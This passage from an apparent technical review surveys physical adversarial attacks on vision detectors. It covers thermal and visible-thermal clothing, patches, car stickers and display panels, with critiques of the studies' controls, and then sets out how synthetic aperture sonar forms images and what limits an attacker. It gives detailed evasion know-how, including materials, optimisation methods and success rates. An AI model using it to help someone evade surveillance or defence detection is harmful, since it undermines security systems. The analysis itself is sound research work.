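| YOLOv7 | 46.29% | 65.16% |
| YOLOv8 | 50.11% | 68.33% |
| YOLO11 | 41.91% | 62.55% |
| Mask R-CNN | 39.22% | 68.04% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 31.06% | 59.73% |
| DINO | 18.55% | 57.29% |

The second coat is clearly the better choice for an attacker who doesn't know the detector. It is less clear how much of each figure comes from the optimised layout, because the researchers give no results for ordinary or randomly patterned clothing on these detectors. Random squares alone fooled YOLOv9 about a quarter of the time, so optimisation may have contributed little to the 18.55% against DINO.

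### Metal film on real cars

Two years earlier, the group had used three-dimensional modelling to hide cars. In *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024), Zhu, Liu and colleagues note that a car is a more complicated target than a person because the area around the engine is much hotter than the rest. Their stickers are thin aluminium film, which takes on the car's temperature but mostly reflects its surroundings because its emissivity is about 0.1, compared with 0.8 for the bodywork.

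The simulation gives each sticker a uniform grey level, so the program only has to choose its outline and position. The program shapes a three-dimensional object and uses the object's shadow as the outline. Zhu and colleagues argue that this gives the search more freedom than moving the outline directly, which needs rules to stop the edge from crossing itself. Further penalties keep the object smooth, so that someone can cut a sticker to the shape of its shadow.

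They tested the stickers on two real Mercedes saloons, one black and one white, on a sunny day at about 25 °C. The results come from 3,688 images taken from various angles and distances. The detector was Faster R-CNN with a threshold of 0.6. They also put small versions on 1:24 scale models warmed with hot water:

| Target | No stickers | Random shapes | Optimised stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cars, engine running | 0.66% | 6.21% | 91.49% |
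| Real cars, engine off for an hour | 1.86% | 5.72% | 88.42% |
| Scale models | 19.08% | 35.37% | 84.86% |

The 85-percentage-point gap between optimised and random stickers on real cars is the largest in any of these physical tests. Scale models would have been misleading, because the detector often missed the models even without stickers. That is a good reason to be cautious about the earlier vehicle results, which came from model cars.

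Zhu and colleagues describe the attack as working from every direction, including above, but they filmed the real cars from a tripod with the camera only 1 to 2 metres high. The evidence for steep views comes from simulation and from models on a turntable. They also filmed in open-air and underground car parks and pooled the results. Shiny film stands out less in a warm garage than under a cold sky, so the attack could be weaker underground, and the pooled figure would not show the difference.

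In simulation, the stickers fooled six other detectors between 73% and 96% of the time. Random stickers often fooled some of those detectors too. YOLOv3 missed the car 87% of the time with optimised stickers and 50% of the time with random ones.

### Warming and cooling patches

HOTCOLD Block, published in 2023, uses wearable pastes that warm or cool the surface, so it can make some areas brighter and others darker than the body. The attacker optimises the size, shape and position of the blocks. These properties survive blurring, and there are few enough of them to optimise with a search that uses only the detector's output. The pastes need no power, but Li and colleagues note that they can't hold their temperature for long and provide only two temperature levels.

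*Thermal Topology Collapse*, a paper from March 2026, describes a later design called UPPA (Universal Physical Patch Attack). It uses cold patches only. The program lays a grid over part of the body, decides which cells to fill and bends their edges. Each edge is a quadratic Bézier curve, a smooth curve set by three control points:

B(t) = (1 − t)²P₀ + 2t(1 − t)P₁ + t²P₂, with t running from 0 to 1.

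P₀ and P₂ are the fixed ends of the edge. P₁ starts halfway between them and can move only at right angles to the edge, by at most 0.45 times the cell width. The middle of the curve moves half as far as P₁. The limit on P₁ keeps neighbouring edges from colliding, so every design consists of separate pieces with smooth outlines.

On stored images, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with quadratic curves but only 41% with cubic ones, which are more flexible. A cubic curve can reproduce any quadratic one, so the best cubic design must be at least as good as the best quadratic design. The paper attributes the lower rate to unstable bends and fragmented patches, but a more likely explanation is that the swarm search, which ran for only ten rounds, failed to find good designs among the extra options. With quadratic curves, simple random search reached 55%, so the swarm search added only seven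 percentage points.

The paper reports physical tests outdoors on YOLOv3, a detector from 2018:

| Distance | Images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8 to 6.0 m | 91 | 100% |
| 6.6 m | 33 | 96.8% |
| 7.2 m | 37 | 96.6% |
| 7.8 m | 34 | 87.1% |
| 8.4 m | 37 | 85.3% |

The paper gives an overall success rate of 92.59%, although the rates at the seven distances average about 95%. The lack of a physical control is a bigger problem. The patches were worn inside a transparent raincoat, which may itself have changed the person's thermal outline, but the paper gives no results for the raincoat alone or for randomly placed patches. It also doesn't report the number of wearers or the results by viewing angle.

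The patches reportedly stay at about 24 °C for up to ten hours without power, but their contrast depends on the clothing around them. On a cold day, the outside of a thick coat could fall to 24 °C or below, and the patches would then disappear in a thermal image or look warm instead of cold. Looking warm would not necessarily end the attack, since white blocks still succeeded 52% of the time in the tests on stored images, but a loss of contrast would be worse.

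### A panel that can change its pattern

If a passive pattern fails, the attacker has to make or arrange a new one. With AdvDisplay, the panel of heated and cooled squares that Li and colleagues presented in 2025, the attacker can instead reset each of the 81 thermoelectric cells. A current moves heat from one face of a cell to the other, and reversing the current moves heat the other way. Sensors measure each cell's temperature, and a controller corrects it. A display that another group built from resistors in 2021 could only heat and had no temperature feedback.

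The design has one temperature per cell, matching the single value that a thermal camera records at each point. Li's group chose the temperatures with an evolutionary search that uses only the detector's confidence scores.

In the physical test, one volunteer held the panel 2 metres from the camera and another stood nearby without one. The panel hid its holder from YOLOv5 in 96.1% of cases. The success rate stayed high when the holder turned up to 30° to either side. It fell by 12 percentage points outdoors and, in the earlier distance tests, by far more at 5 metres.

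The physical success rate of 96.1% is about twice the 48.2% that the same design achieved on stored images. Distance may explain part of the difference, because at 2 metres a panel 36 centimetres wide is large in the image, and it also covers much of the holder's torso. Panels with random temperatures succeeded 29.6% of the time on stored images, but Li and colleagues report no physical test of one, so it is unknown how much of the 96.1% is due to optimisation.

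### Comparing the designs

The designs differ at least as much in how someone could use them as in how well they fool a detector:

| Design | Power and duration | Visibility to people | Angles | To change the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulbs (2021) | Needs power throughout | Obvious | One side, usually the front | Rebuild the board |
| Aerogel clothing (2022) | No power | Squares on the outside | All round, weakest at the sides | Make a new garment |
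| HOTCOLD Block (2023) | No power, but fades | Less obvious than bulbs | About 30° to either side | Apply new blocks |
| Shaped patches (2023) | No power | On the outside | Tested to 30° either side | Cut a new patch |
| Car stickers (2024) | No power | Like other car stickers | All round | Cut new stickers |
| AdvDisplay (2025) | 196 W | Obvious | Tested to 30° either side | Reset the temperatures |
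| UPPA (March 2026) | No power, up to 10 hours | Could go under clothing | No figures | Arrange new patches |
| 3D-modelled clothing (August 2026) | No power, tested for 5 hours | Squares inside the coat | All round, weakest at the sides | Rearrange the squares |

Few of the claims about visibility have much evidence. For UPPA, twenty volunteers rated pictures of four designs for inconspicuousness on a five-point scale. UPPA averaged 3.60 and HOTCOLD Block 2.65. The 2026 coat conceals its squares inside, a clear improvement on the 2022 clothing, but nobody has tested whether passers-by would notice the coat.

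Some designs also need a new pattern for each person or scene. Zhu and colleagues ran the published code for the shaped patches and found that it optimised a new patch for each image. The 2026 UPPA paper says all earlier thermal attacks on people have this limitation and calls UPPA the first universal one, meaning that a single pattern works for everyone. That is doubtful, because Zhu's group had optimised the 2022 clothing over a whole set of images with the stated aim of fooling detectors on different people, and several volunteers wore the same pattern. Any of these designs may still need a new pattern for a new detector.

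Ranking these attacks by success rate would mean little, partly because the studies measured success differently. Wei and colleagues set the detection threshold at 0.5, the car study at 0.6 and the 2026 clothing study at 0.7. The UPPA paper and Li's group counted only people whom the detector would otherwise have found, while the clothing study counted everyone the detector missed. The tasks also differed. Li's volunteer held a panel up to a camera 2 metres away, while the people in the 2026 coat turned through a full circle up to 7 metres away.

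Results for the same design can also differ widely between studies. Wei's and Li's groups both simulated the bulbs and the 2022 clothing on stored images in which the detector started with an average precision of 100%. In Wei's test, the bulbs cut it to 35.9% and the clothing to 12.3%. In Li's, the clothing cut it to 64.1% and the bulbs only to 84.4%, barely below the 87.2% measured with a random panel. The two groups used different detectors and sets of images, and either difference could explain much of the gap.

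Reported success rates vary even more for vehicles. Wei and colleagues reported a 92.8% success rate for their shaped patches, but when Zhu's group adapted the method to a simulated full-size car seen from all sides, it succeeded 15% of the time, slightly less often than random shapes. The adapted method had to use one pattern for every viewing direction, which it was not designed to do.

Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies, particularly when they test an optimised pattern against a random one made from the same material. The physical tests of the 2022 clothing, the car stickers and the 2026 clothing included this control. The tests of the shaped patches, AdvDisplay and UPPA did not, so their success rates of over 90% are weaker evidence than the 2026 clothing's 80% that optimising the pattern helps.

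## Attacks on visible and thermal cameras at once

Visible-light and thermal cameras record different things, so pairing them is a natural defence. A colour print can fool a visible-light detector while leaving the thermal image almost unchanged, and insulation inside a coat changes the thermal image while the coat looks ordinary. *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (Hu and Shi, 2023) describes attacks on one kind of camera as ineffective against a pair. But an attacker can design for both cameras, and researchers have been developing such attacks since at least 2022.

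### Two detectors or one

A system with two cameras can run a separate detector on each picture. If it raises the alarm when either detector finds a person, the attacker has to achieve

max( f_vis, f_ir ) < threshold,

where f_vis and f_ir are the two detectors' scores for that person. Some systems might report only people whom both detectors find, which reduces false alarms. Fooling either detector is then enough, so the second camera makes the attacker's job easier.

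A fused detector takes a visible and a thermal image and returns one set of bounding boxes. Early fusion combines the images before the network processes them, mid fusion combines the features the network extracts from each, and late fusion combines the predictions made from each. The attacker has only one final score to lower, but strong evidence in one image may keep that score high.

### One outline for both cameras

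In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) optimised the outline of a patch because visible and thermal cameras can both record it. They made the patch from aerogel, the insulating material used in the group's thermal patches. Aerogel looks white in visible light and dark in a thermal image, so the same shape appears in both images.

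The program places points around a circle and joins them with a smooth curve. Each point stays within its own wedge of the circle, which stops the outline from crossing itself. An evolutionary search then tries many outlines, guided only by the two detectors' confidence scores.

One score may fall much faster than the other, so the program measures progress against each detector as

d = (s₀ − s) / (s₀ − threshold),

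where s₀ is the score without the patch and s the score with it. It ranks outlines by the smaller of the two values. Suppose both detectors start at 0.9 and the threshold is 0.7. A lopsided outline that lowers the scores to 0.5 and 0.8 has d values of 2 and 0.5, while a balanced one that lowers both to 0.68 has 1.1 for each. Adding the values would favour the lopsided outline, although one detector still finds the person. Taking the smaller value favours the balanced outline, which works on both.

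On 120 stored images of pedestrians, the attack succeeded 73.33% of the time against YOLOv3 and 69.17% against Faster R-CNN. An attack counted as a success only if the visible and infrared detectors both missed the person. Ranking by the sum instead reduced the YOLOv3 rate to 50.83%. Circles, squares and other simple shapes in the same positions succeeded 5.23% of the time, so the outline mattered. However, the program designed a new outline for each pedestrian, which is easier than finding one that works for everybody.

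With real patches, the success rate was 73.5% when the person faced the cameras from 4 metres away, but 46.5% when the person turned by 30°. Turning distorts the outline in the picture. An extended version of the paper, *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), adds such distortions to the optimisation.

Hu and Shi argue that a plain white patch is too weak in visible light. Their program first finds the octagon that best fools the thermal detector, then fills it with coloured squares optimised to fool the visible-light detector. The patch is a printed poster with cooling material behind it. The colours give the attacker many more options in visible light, but the pattern must fit an outline chosen for the thermal camera.

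### Colours that warm up differently

*CDUPatch* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a colour pattern that also appears in the thermal image, because dark colours warm up more than light ones in the sun. The researchers photographed printed foam boards with visible and thermal cameras and trained a small network to convert each colour into a thermal grey level. The attack program can then adjust the colours to fool both detectors, but it can't choose the thermal pattern independently of the colours.

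CDUPatch had success rates of 58 to 75% on stored images from four datasets, compared with 34 to 55% for the unified patch and 21 to 41% for the two-stage patch. It also uses a single pattern for all vehicles.

The thermal half of the attack depends heavily on the weather. Long and colleagues say that sunlight is always present, whether the sky is clear or cloudy, and give the surface temperature as

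T = ( αG / εσ + T₀⁴ )^(1/4),

where α is the share of sunlight absorbed, G the sunlight in watts per square metre and T₀ the air temperature. The formula assumes that the surface loses heat only by radiation, so it leaves out wind. The table gives the temperature difference between a black area with α = 0.9 and a white one with α = 0.2, in air at 27 °C. The last two columns assume total heat losses of 20 and 40 W/m² per degree.

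| Sunlight | Formula without wind | Breeze | Stronger wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 W/m² | 44 °C | 18 °C | 9 °C |
| 50 W/m², a dull day | 6 °C | 2 °C | 1 °C |
| None | 0 °C | 0 °C | 0 °C |

The missing wind term doesn't directly affect the patch design, because the network learned from photographs. But the researchers took those photographs in stable lighting, and the network gives each colour a fixed grey level. The researchers vary the brightness during optimisation, which may help with moderate changes in the weather. This can't help at night, when thermal cameras are most useful, because the colour pattern disappears from the thermal image.

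The temperature pattern also depends on the material. About half of the sun's energy is near infrared, so two inks that look alike can warm by different amounts. Foam conducts heat poorly, which helps neighbouring colours stay at different temperatures. In a painted steel roof, heat would spread sideways by several centimetres. On clothing, the pattern would change as the wearer turned or the fabric folded.

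For the physical trials, Long's group put foam boards 1.2 metres wide on car roofs and filmed them from drones. The group reports that three patches worked from all sides and at distances from 10 or 20 metres to 90 or 100 metres, but doesn't give a success rate for each condition. In another comparison that the paper calls real-world, single-colour boards hid vehicles from the infrared detector 5 to 11% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the optimised pattern. The paper doesn't give the number of trials or describe any tests at night, in measured wind or on fabric.

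### Materials that work without sunlight

In *MEC-Patch*, Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) also object that temperature patterns depend on light and wind, and they propose patches made from materials with different emissivities. In simulated scenes that included snow, desert and a city at night, their patch fooled five detectors 54 to 59% of the time, compared with 15 to 21% for the unified patch.

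The simulation is too favourable to the attack because it leaves out the radiation that the materials reflect. For two surfaces at 300 K with emissivities of 0.15 and 0.9, the emitted radiation differs by 344 W/m². If both surfaces also reflect radiation from surroundings at 280 K, the total difference falls to 83 W/m².

*Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes an earlier patch, MAP, designed around the measured colour and thermal brightness of aluminium, steel and sandpaper. According to Hu and Shi, covering the metal with a printed poster weakened the thermal contrast. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025) describes clothing with a built-in heater. Above 30 °C, its black surface turns transparent and reveals a printed pattern, while the heat changes the thermal image. The wearer can choose when to reveal the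 pattern, but hot weather might also reveal it.

### Tests on fused detectors

The best physical evidence comes from the Tsinghua group that made the insulated coat. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a shirt and trousers covered in small squares, each either printed fabric or aluminium film, so the film doesn't cover the print. An earlier design laid transparent film over a printed pattern, and the film blocked 30% of the light.

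The choice of material complicates the optimisation, because colours can change gradually but each square must be either film or fabric. In each round, the program fixes the material of a random 70% of the squares and adjusts their colours. For the other squares, it fixes the colours and adjusts a number on a scale from film to fabric, which it rounds at the end. In simulation, this method raised the success rates from 46–88% to 99–100%.

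Five volunteers then wore the clothing indoors and outdoors, at different times from morning to nightfall. The researchers filmed them from all sides at 2 to 15 metres and collected 5,220 pairs of images. The table gives the share of people each detector missed, with a threshold of 0.6:

| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Random pattern | Unified patch | Optimised clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15.2% | 15.6% | 33.4% | 73.5% |
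| Mid fusion | 19.6% | 21.5% | 33.3% | 76.5% |
| Late fusion | 15.3% | 15.3% | 27.6% | 79.2% |
| Separate YOLO11, visible | 9.4% | 8.8% | 21.0% | 61.2% |
| Separate YOLO11, thermal | 11.6% | 9.7% | 22.2% | 64.4% |

Random patterns had almost no effect, so nearly all of the attack's success came from the optimised layout. The unified patch did far worse than in its original tests, probably in part because people held it in front of them while the cameras recorded from every side.

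In this test, the clothing fooled the fused detectors more often than the separate visible and thermal detectors. Part of the gap arose because the fused detectors, which date from 2022, were weaker and missed more people in ordinary clothes. Even after subtracting those misses, the clothing raised the miss rate by 57 to 64 percentage points for the fused detectors and by about 52 for each separate detector.

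The simulated transfer results are less clear, but the particular model seems to matter more than whether the system fuses its images. Clothing designed for any of the fused detectors fooled the separate YOLO11 pair at most 1% of the time, while the same designs fooled a separate pair of Deformable DETR detectors 49 to 92% of the time. A design optimised on all four target systems fooled detectors not used in the optimisation 76 to 99% of the time.

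In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, a different team (Zhu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tested patches on stored images against COMO, a newer fused detector. CDUPatch succeeded 24 to 55% of the time across four image collections, the unified patch 23 to 54% and random patches 3 to 9%. The researchers suggest that COMO can still match the visible and infrared evidence because both appear in the same place.

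Their own attack, CamoShift, makes the infrared target appear in a different place from the visible one. It succeeded against COMO 57 to 66% of the time. Its patch might be printable, but CamoShift is still a digital attack because a program creates the shift by cutting the target out of the infrared image, filling the gap and pasting the target back elsewhere. Cameras that take their pictures at slightly different moments can produce a similar mismatch when the target moves, but the researchers describe no way for an attacker to control it.

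### When only one camera is fooled

Wei's group counts an attack as successful only if both detectors fail, but not every paper is as strict. Long's group defines success as the relative fall in detections but doesn't explain how it combines the results from the two cameras. The overall rate appears to be a simple average, which would count a vehicle hidden from only one camera as half a success. On the group's own image collection, CDUPatch's success rate against YOLOv5 was 69.2% in visible light and 73.8% in infrared, and the reported overall rate of 71.5% is the average of the two. The YOLOv8 figures also fit this pattern.

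Zhu's group at Tsinghua reports the two rates separately. Separate rates can't give the joint rate, but they do limit it. It can't exceed the lower of the two, or fall below their sum minus 100%:

| Attack | Reported result | Hidden from both cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Unified patch, YOLOv3, stored images | 73.33% | 73.33% |
| CDUPatch, YOLOv5, stored images | 71.5% | 43–69% |
| Clothing, separate YOLO11 detectors, physical test | 61.2% and 64.4% | 26–61% |

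### What the second camera costs the attacker

Adding a second camera lowered the success rate and raised the attacker's cost, but neither by enough to stop a well-prepared attacker. The most useful comparison is between two aerogel designs from Wei's group, one made for thermal cameras alone and the other for both kinds:

| Physical test | Thermal camera only | Both cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Facing the camera at 4 m | 94.7% | 73.5% |
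| Turned by 30° | 83.4% | 46.5% |
| At 6 m | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| Seated | 76.7% | 61.5% |
| Outdoors | 87.7% | 57.0% |

The designs differ in shape, and the test on both cameras used a detection threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.5. The higher threshold can't explain the lower success rates, because it makes evading detection easier.

Attacking both cameras at once mainly adds design work. Hu and Shi put the materials for their patch at no more than $5, and the Tsinghua clothing uses ordinary fabric and aluminium film. But the attacker has to know how each material appears in both visible and thermal images, and needs access to both detectors or good substitutes for them.

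When Long's group designed the attack without the colour-to-infrared mapping, the success rate against the infrared YOLOv5 detector fell from 73.8% to 20.7%. The visible rate also fell, from 69.2% to 41.3%, although ignoring the infrared camera should have made the visible attack easier. Removing the mapping may therefore have weakened the optimisation in some other way, and the fall in the infrared rate may overstate the mapping's value.

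## How synthetic aperture sonar forms an image and what an attacker could change

Visible-light and thermal cameras record a picture in one short exposure. A synthetic aperture sonar (SAS) computes its picture of the seabed from the echoes of many sound pulses, which a moving vehicle sends out over several seconds or longer. To change one spot in that picture, an attacker has to change the echoes from that spot for most of those pulses.

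Navies use SAS to search for mines, and archaeologists and engineers use it to find wrecks and inspect pipelines. Its advantage is fine detail at long range. According to Hydro International's *Synthetic Aperture Sonar Challenges* (2008), even a high-end side-scan sonar can resolve 10-centimetre details only out to about 50 metres, whereas SAS gives better resolution at up to hundreds of metres. Neural networks increasingly classify the objects in SAS images, so an attacker can target these networks as they would those that classify camera images.

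### From a ping to a picture

The sonar sends out a short pulse of sound, called a ping, and its receivers record the echoes. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in seawater, so an echo that arrives after 0.133 seconds comes from 100 metres away. Every point 100 metres away within the beam returns its echo at the same moment, so the delay doesn't show which direction the echo came from.

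Gerg, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *GPU Acceleration for Synthetic Aperture Sonar Image Reconstruction*, write the recording as

e(t) ≈ ∫ σ(x) / (r₁r₂) · q(t − (r₁ + r₂)/c) dx.

Here q is the transmitted pulse, c is the speed of sound and σ(x) is how strongly the point x scatters sound. The distance from the transmitter to x is r₁, and the distance from x to the receiver is r₂. The recording is therefore a sum of weakened, delayed copies of the pulse, one for each point on the seabed, and the software has to recover σ from this sum.

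It starts with matched filtering. Most SAS systems send a fairly long pulse, which carries more energy than a short one, and vary its frequency while it lasts. The software slides a copy of the pulse along the recording and measures how well the two agree at each moment:

s(t) = ∫ e(τ) q(τ − t) dτ.

Matched filtering produces a narrow peak where the copy of the pulse lines up with each echo. The peak lasts about 1/B seconds, where B is the pulse's bandwidth, the range of frequencies it contains. Without this filtering, a 10-millisecond pulse would smear every point over 7.5 metres of range. If the pulse has a bandwidth of 30 kHz, filtering reduces the smear to 25 millimetres.

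The software then combines the recordings from successive positions, which is called beamforming. Hansen, in *Introduction to Synthetic Aperture Sonar*, gives the simplest method, delay-and-sum:

γ(x, y) = (1/N) Σ Aₙ sₙ(tₙ), with tₙ = (r₁ + rₙ)/c.

For each pixel, the software calculates when an echo from the spot it represents would have reached each of the N receiver positions. It reads each recording at that time, applies a weight Aₙ and adds the values. Echoes from that spot all have the same phase (position in the wave's cycle) and reinforce each other. Echoes from elsewhere have different phases and mostly cancel. The brightness of the pixel is the magnitude of the sum. The stretch of track that contributes to the pixel, called the synthetic aperture, works like a single receiver of the same length.

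### A sonar that resolves 25 millimetres

Consider a sonar with a centre frequency of 100 kHz, a bandwidth of 30 kHz and receiver elements 5 centimetres long, on a vehicle travelling at 1.5 metres per second:

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelength λ | c / frequency | 15 mm |
| Range resolution | c / 2B | 25 mm |
| Along-track resolution | D / 2 | 25 mm |
| Beam width | λ / D | 0.3 radians, or 17° |
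| Synthetic aperture at R = 100 m | Rλ / D | 30 m |
| Time to cover the aperture | aperture / speed | 20 s |
| Shift that reverses an echo's phase | λ / 4 | 3.75 mm |

Along-track resolution is D/2, where D is the length of the sonar element, so, counterintuitively, a smaller element gives a sharper image. The element's beam is about λ/D radians wide, where λ is the wavelength, so a point at range R stays in the beam while the vehicle travels L = Rλ/D. An aperture of length L can separate points Rλ/(2L) apart, which equals D/2 because range and wavelength cancel. At longer range or lower frequency, the vehicle needs a longer aperture to keep the same resolution.

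The resolution of real systems agrees well with the formulas. Hansen gives a resolution of 3 centimetres in both directions for the HISAS 1030, a Norwegian sonar with the same centre frequency and bandwidth. Blanford and Williams built a laboratory synthetic aperture sonar that works in air, described in *Understanding model fidelity for training synthetic aperture sonar image classifiers*. For its 20 kHz bandwidth and 1.91-centimetre loudspeaker, the formulas give about 9 millimetres in range and 10 millimetres along the track. Blanford and Williams report about 9 millimetres in each direction.

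The sonar needs a recording every 25 millimetres along the track, but sound is so slow that the vehicle moves 200 millimetres before an echo returns from 100 metres away. Almost all SAS systems therefore carry a row of receivers, so that one ping supplies recordings at several positions. In this case, a row of eight is just long enough. The 30-metre aperture then takes 150 pings, and each pixel at 100 metres combines 1,200 recordings.

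The last row of the table has no equivalent for cameras. If a reflector moves 3.75 millimetres away from the sonar, the round trip grows by 7.5 millimetres, which is half a wavelength, so a crest arrives where a trough would have been. Moving a printed patch by the same distance would barely change a photograph.

### Speckle, highlights and shadows

Each 25-millimetre cell contains many small reflectors, such as sand grains, gravel and bits of shell. Their echoes may reinforce each other in one cell and nearly cancel in the next, depending on where each grain lies to within a few millimetres. This graininess is called speckle. On perfectly uniform sand, about one pixel in ten has less than a tenth of the average intensity, and one in twenty has more than three times the average.

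An object usually appears as a bright area, or highlight, with a dark shadow behind it. The highlight comes from surfaces that send sound back to the sonar, and the shadow is the part of the seabed that the sound can't reach. If the sonar travels at height H above a flat seabed, an object of height h at horizontal distance x casts a shadow hx/(H − h) long. For a sonar 20 metres above the seabed, an object half a metre tall and 100 metres away casts a shadow 2.6 metres long, or about 100 resolution cells.

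The sides of the shadow are blurred because the vehicle travels 30 metres while collecting the echoes. Its line of sight past the object turns by 17° over that distance, so sound reaches some of the shadow from one end of the track but not the other. The part that stays dark for the whole pass narrows to nothing about 1.7 metres behind an object half a metre wide. A higher frequency gives a sharper shadow because the same resolution then needs a shorter aperture.

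Hansen's chapter shows SAS images of two drums, each about 0.9 metres long, which a second vehicle later photographed. One drum has holes and severe damage. In its SAS image, the back end is visible and stray sound partly fills the shadow. The other drum looks more intact and has a darker shadow. Physical changes to an object can therefore alter its SAS image, but Hansen does not report how a classifier would label either drum.

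### Why a pixel pattern can't be copied into the water

A digital attacker can add any value to any pixel of a finished SAS image. In the water, an attacker can change only the reflectivity of the scene, γ, and the sonar then forms the image

image = | h ∗ γ |.

The function h is the image of a single point, and the convolution ∗ spreads every point of γ into that shape. If the attacker changes γ by Δ, the image becomes |h ∗ γ + h ∗ Δ|. The change is also spread out by h, and it combines with the existing echoes before the software takes the magnitude.

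*Resolution Measurement for SAS* (2019) derives the along-track response of an evenly weighted aperture as a sinc function, which has a central peak and smaller ripples, called sidelobes, on both sides. In its worked example, the first sidelobe is about 36 millimetres from the peak and has 22% of its amplitude. A reflector whose echo has ten times the amplitude of the surrounding seabed's would therefore add sidelobes about twice as strong as the seabed's echo. The software can reduce sidelobes by giving less weight to the ends of the aperture, but this widens the central peak. Either way, the echo spreads into neighbouring pixels, so an attacker can't set them independently.

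The phase of the added echo is a bigger problem for the attacker. Suppose a pixel has an amplitude of 1 and the attacker adds a reflector whose echo has an amplitude of 0.5. The pixel rises to 1.5 if the echoes are in phase, but falls to 0.5 if the reflector is 3.75 millimetres nearer or farther away. The attacker would have to place the reflector to within about a millimetre relative to the grains around it just to know whether it will brighten or darken the pixel.

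Even a correctly placed reflector may have the wrong effect on the next survey. For example, the echoes from two stones 20 millimetres apart along the track may reinforce each other on one survey. If the vehicle returns on a course about 11° different, the distance to one stone changes by 3.75 millimetres relative to the other, and the echoes cancel. A physical attacker has to act before the image's speckle exists, whereas a digital attacker can tailor a pattern to the speckle in a stored image.

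Speckle is also much stronger than a typical digital perturbation. Blanford and Williams gave their networks images with a brightness range of 40 decibels, where 20 decibels is a tenfold change in amplitude. If 256 grey levels covered that range, the 8-level perturbation limit in the TNO attack on vehicle video would equal about 1.3 decibels, while speckle has a standard deviation of 5.6 decibels. A faint pattern might still work on average, as adversarial patterns in noisy photographs sometimes do, but the attacker would have to optimise it over many possible speckle patterns.

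The change also has to last throughout the aperture. If a reflector returns an echo along only 10 of the 30 metres, its peak has a third of the full amplitude and is three times as wide, at 75 millimetres. Hansen, Groen and Callow point out in *Image Enhancement in Synthetic Aperture Sonar* that SAS data allow types of later processing that side-scan images don't. An analyst could, for instance, form separate images from different parts of the aperture and look for an object that appears in only one of them.

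An attacker could more realistically change coarse features. A highlight or shadow that covers dozens of cells does not depend on the phase in any one of them, just as the large squares in the thermal coat did not depend on exact pixel values. The altered image would look more like an image of a different object than like one with the faint patterns used in digital attacks.

### Motion and sound speed

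Delay-and-sum works only if the software has accurate receiver positions. An undetected sideways drift of 3.75 millimetres reverses an echo's phase, just as moving the reflector does. If the vehicle is off by that much for half of the aperture, the echoes from the two halves cancel at the correct pixel, and the reflector appears as two weaker peaks, one on each side of it.

Satellite navigation doesn't work underwater, and Gerg and colleagues say that the inertial sensors in underwater vehicles are not accurate enough for SAS. SAS systems therefore usually estimate the vehicle's motion from the echoes, which is called micronavigation. The vehicle pings often enough that some receivers record from nearly the same effective positions as others did one ping earlier. Software compares these overlapping recordings, and any delay between them shows how far the vehicle has moved sideways or vertically.

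Gerg's group measures the delays at many ranges and estimates the motion for all pings together, favouring a smooth path and giving less weight to measurements that disagree strongly with the rest. A disagreement of 10 units adds 9.5 to the total error, compared with 100 if errors were squared in the ordinary way. *A New Framework for Synthetic Aperture Sonar Micronavigation* (2017) shows in a simulation that motion errors blur a SAS image and that estimating them from the echoes can restore it.

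One altered object would probably have little effect on the estimate of the sonar's path, because most of the measurements come from other parts of the seabed. Loud interference could do more damage by making successive recordings harder to match. But an error in the estimated path affects everything the sonar records during the affected pings, so the attacker would be more likely to blur a whole strip of seabed than to change one object in a chosen way.

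The image also depends on the speed of sound. Hansen writes that it can vary by up to 2% along the path of the sound, and Geilhufe (2019) gives up to 4% across depths and seasons. In the worked case, an uncorrected error of 1% would put the echoes from the ends of the aperture about three wavelengths out of step with those from the middle, which would blur the image badly. Operators therefore measure the water's temperature, salinity and depth, or use autofocus software to sharpen the image afterwards. The attacker cannot know in advance how much error will remain.

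Some surveys follow a circle around the object. Callow, Synnes and colleagues, in *Autofocus for Circular Synthetic Aperture Imaging*, say that a circular track needs estimates of motion, sound speed and seabed shape that are orders of magnitude better than a straight track does. The sonar also views the object from every side, so an attacker's change would have to work from all of them.

### Changing an object's material, shape or position

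How strongly a surface reflects depends on the acoustic impedance Z of the materials, which is their density multiplied by the speed of sound in them. For sound that meets a thick material head-on, the reflected share of the amplitude is

(Z₂ − Z₁) / (Z₂ + Z₁),

where Z₁ is the impedance of the water and Z₂ that of the material. Steel has about 30 times the impedance of water, so it reflects about 94%. A different material can make the highlight weaker or stronger, but the shadow remains as long as the object stops sound from getting through. Changing the highlight alone may not be enough to fool a classifier that has also learned from shadows.

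A change that relies on interference between echoes is tuned to one frequency, so it loses some of its effect across the pulse's full bandwidth. For example, if two equal reflectors lie in the same cell, one 3.75 millimetres behind the other, their echoes cancel completely at 100 kHz. At 85 and 115 kHz, the edges of the sonar's band, 23% of the combined amplitude remains.

Acoustic metasurfaces, which are thin layers with small structures that alter the phase or direction of reflected sound, have the same difficulty. Many rely on resonance, which works best close to one frequency. Against the sonar in the worked case, a metasurface would have to control sound over 30 kHz of bandwidth and 17° of viewing angle, and keep doing so under water pressure and a layer of silt. There seems to be no published test of a metasurface against a SAS classifier, in the water or in simulation.

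The effect of shape depends on the viewing direction. A flat plate half a metre wide reflects sound like a mirror, so at 100 kHz the sonar receives its main echo over only about 1.7°, or roughly 3 of the 30 metres of track. If the plate faces the wrong way, the sonar may miss this echo. A sphere looks similar from all sides but returns a weaker echo than a plate that faces the sonar.

Corner reflectors return waves towards their source over a wide range of angles. *SAAIPAA* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulated attacks that used them against radar target recognition. Corner reflectors can also be made for sonar, but the radar results do not show how a SAS classifier would respond to them.

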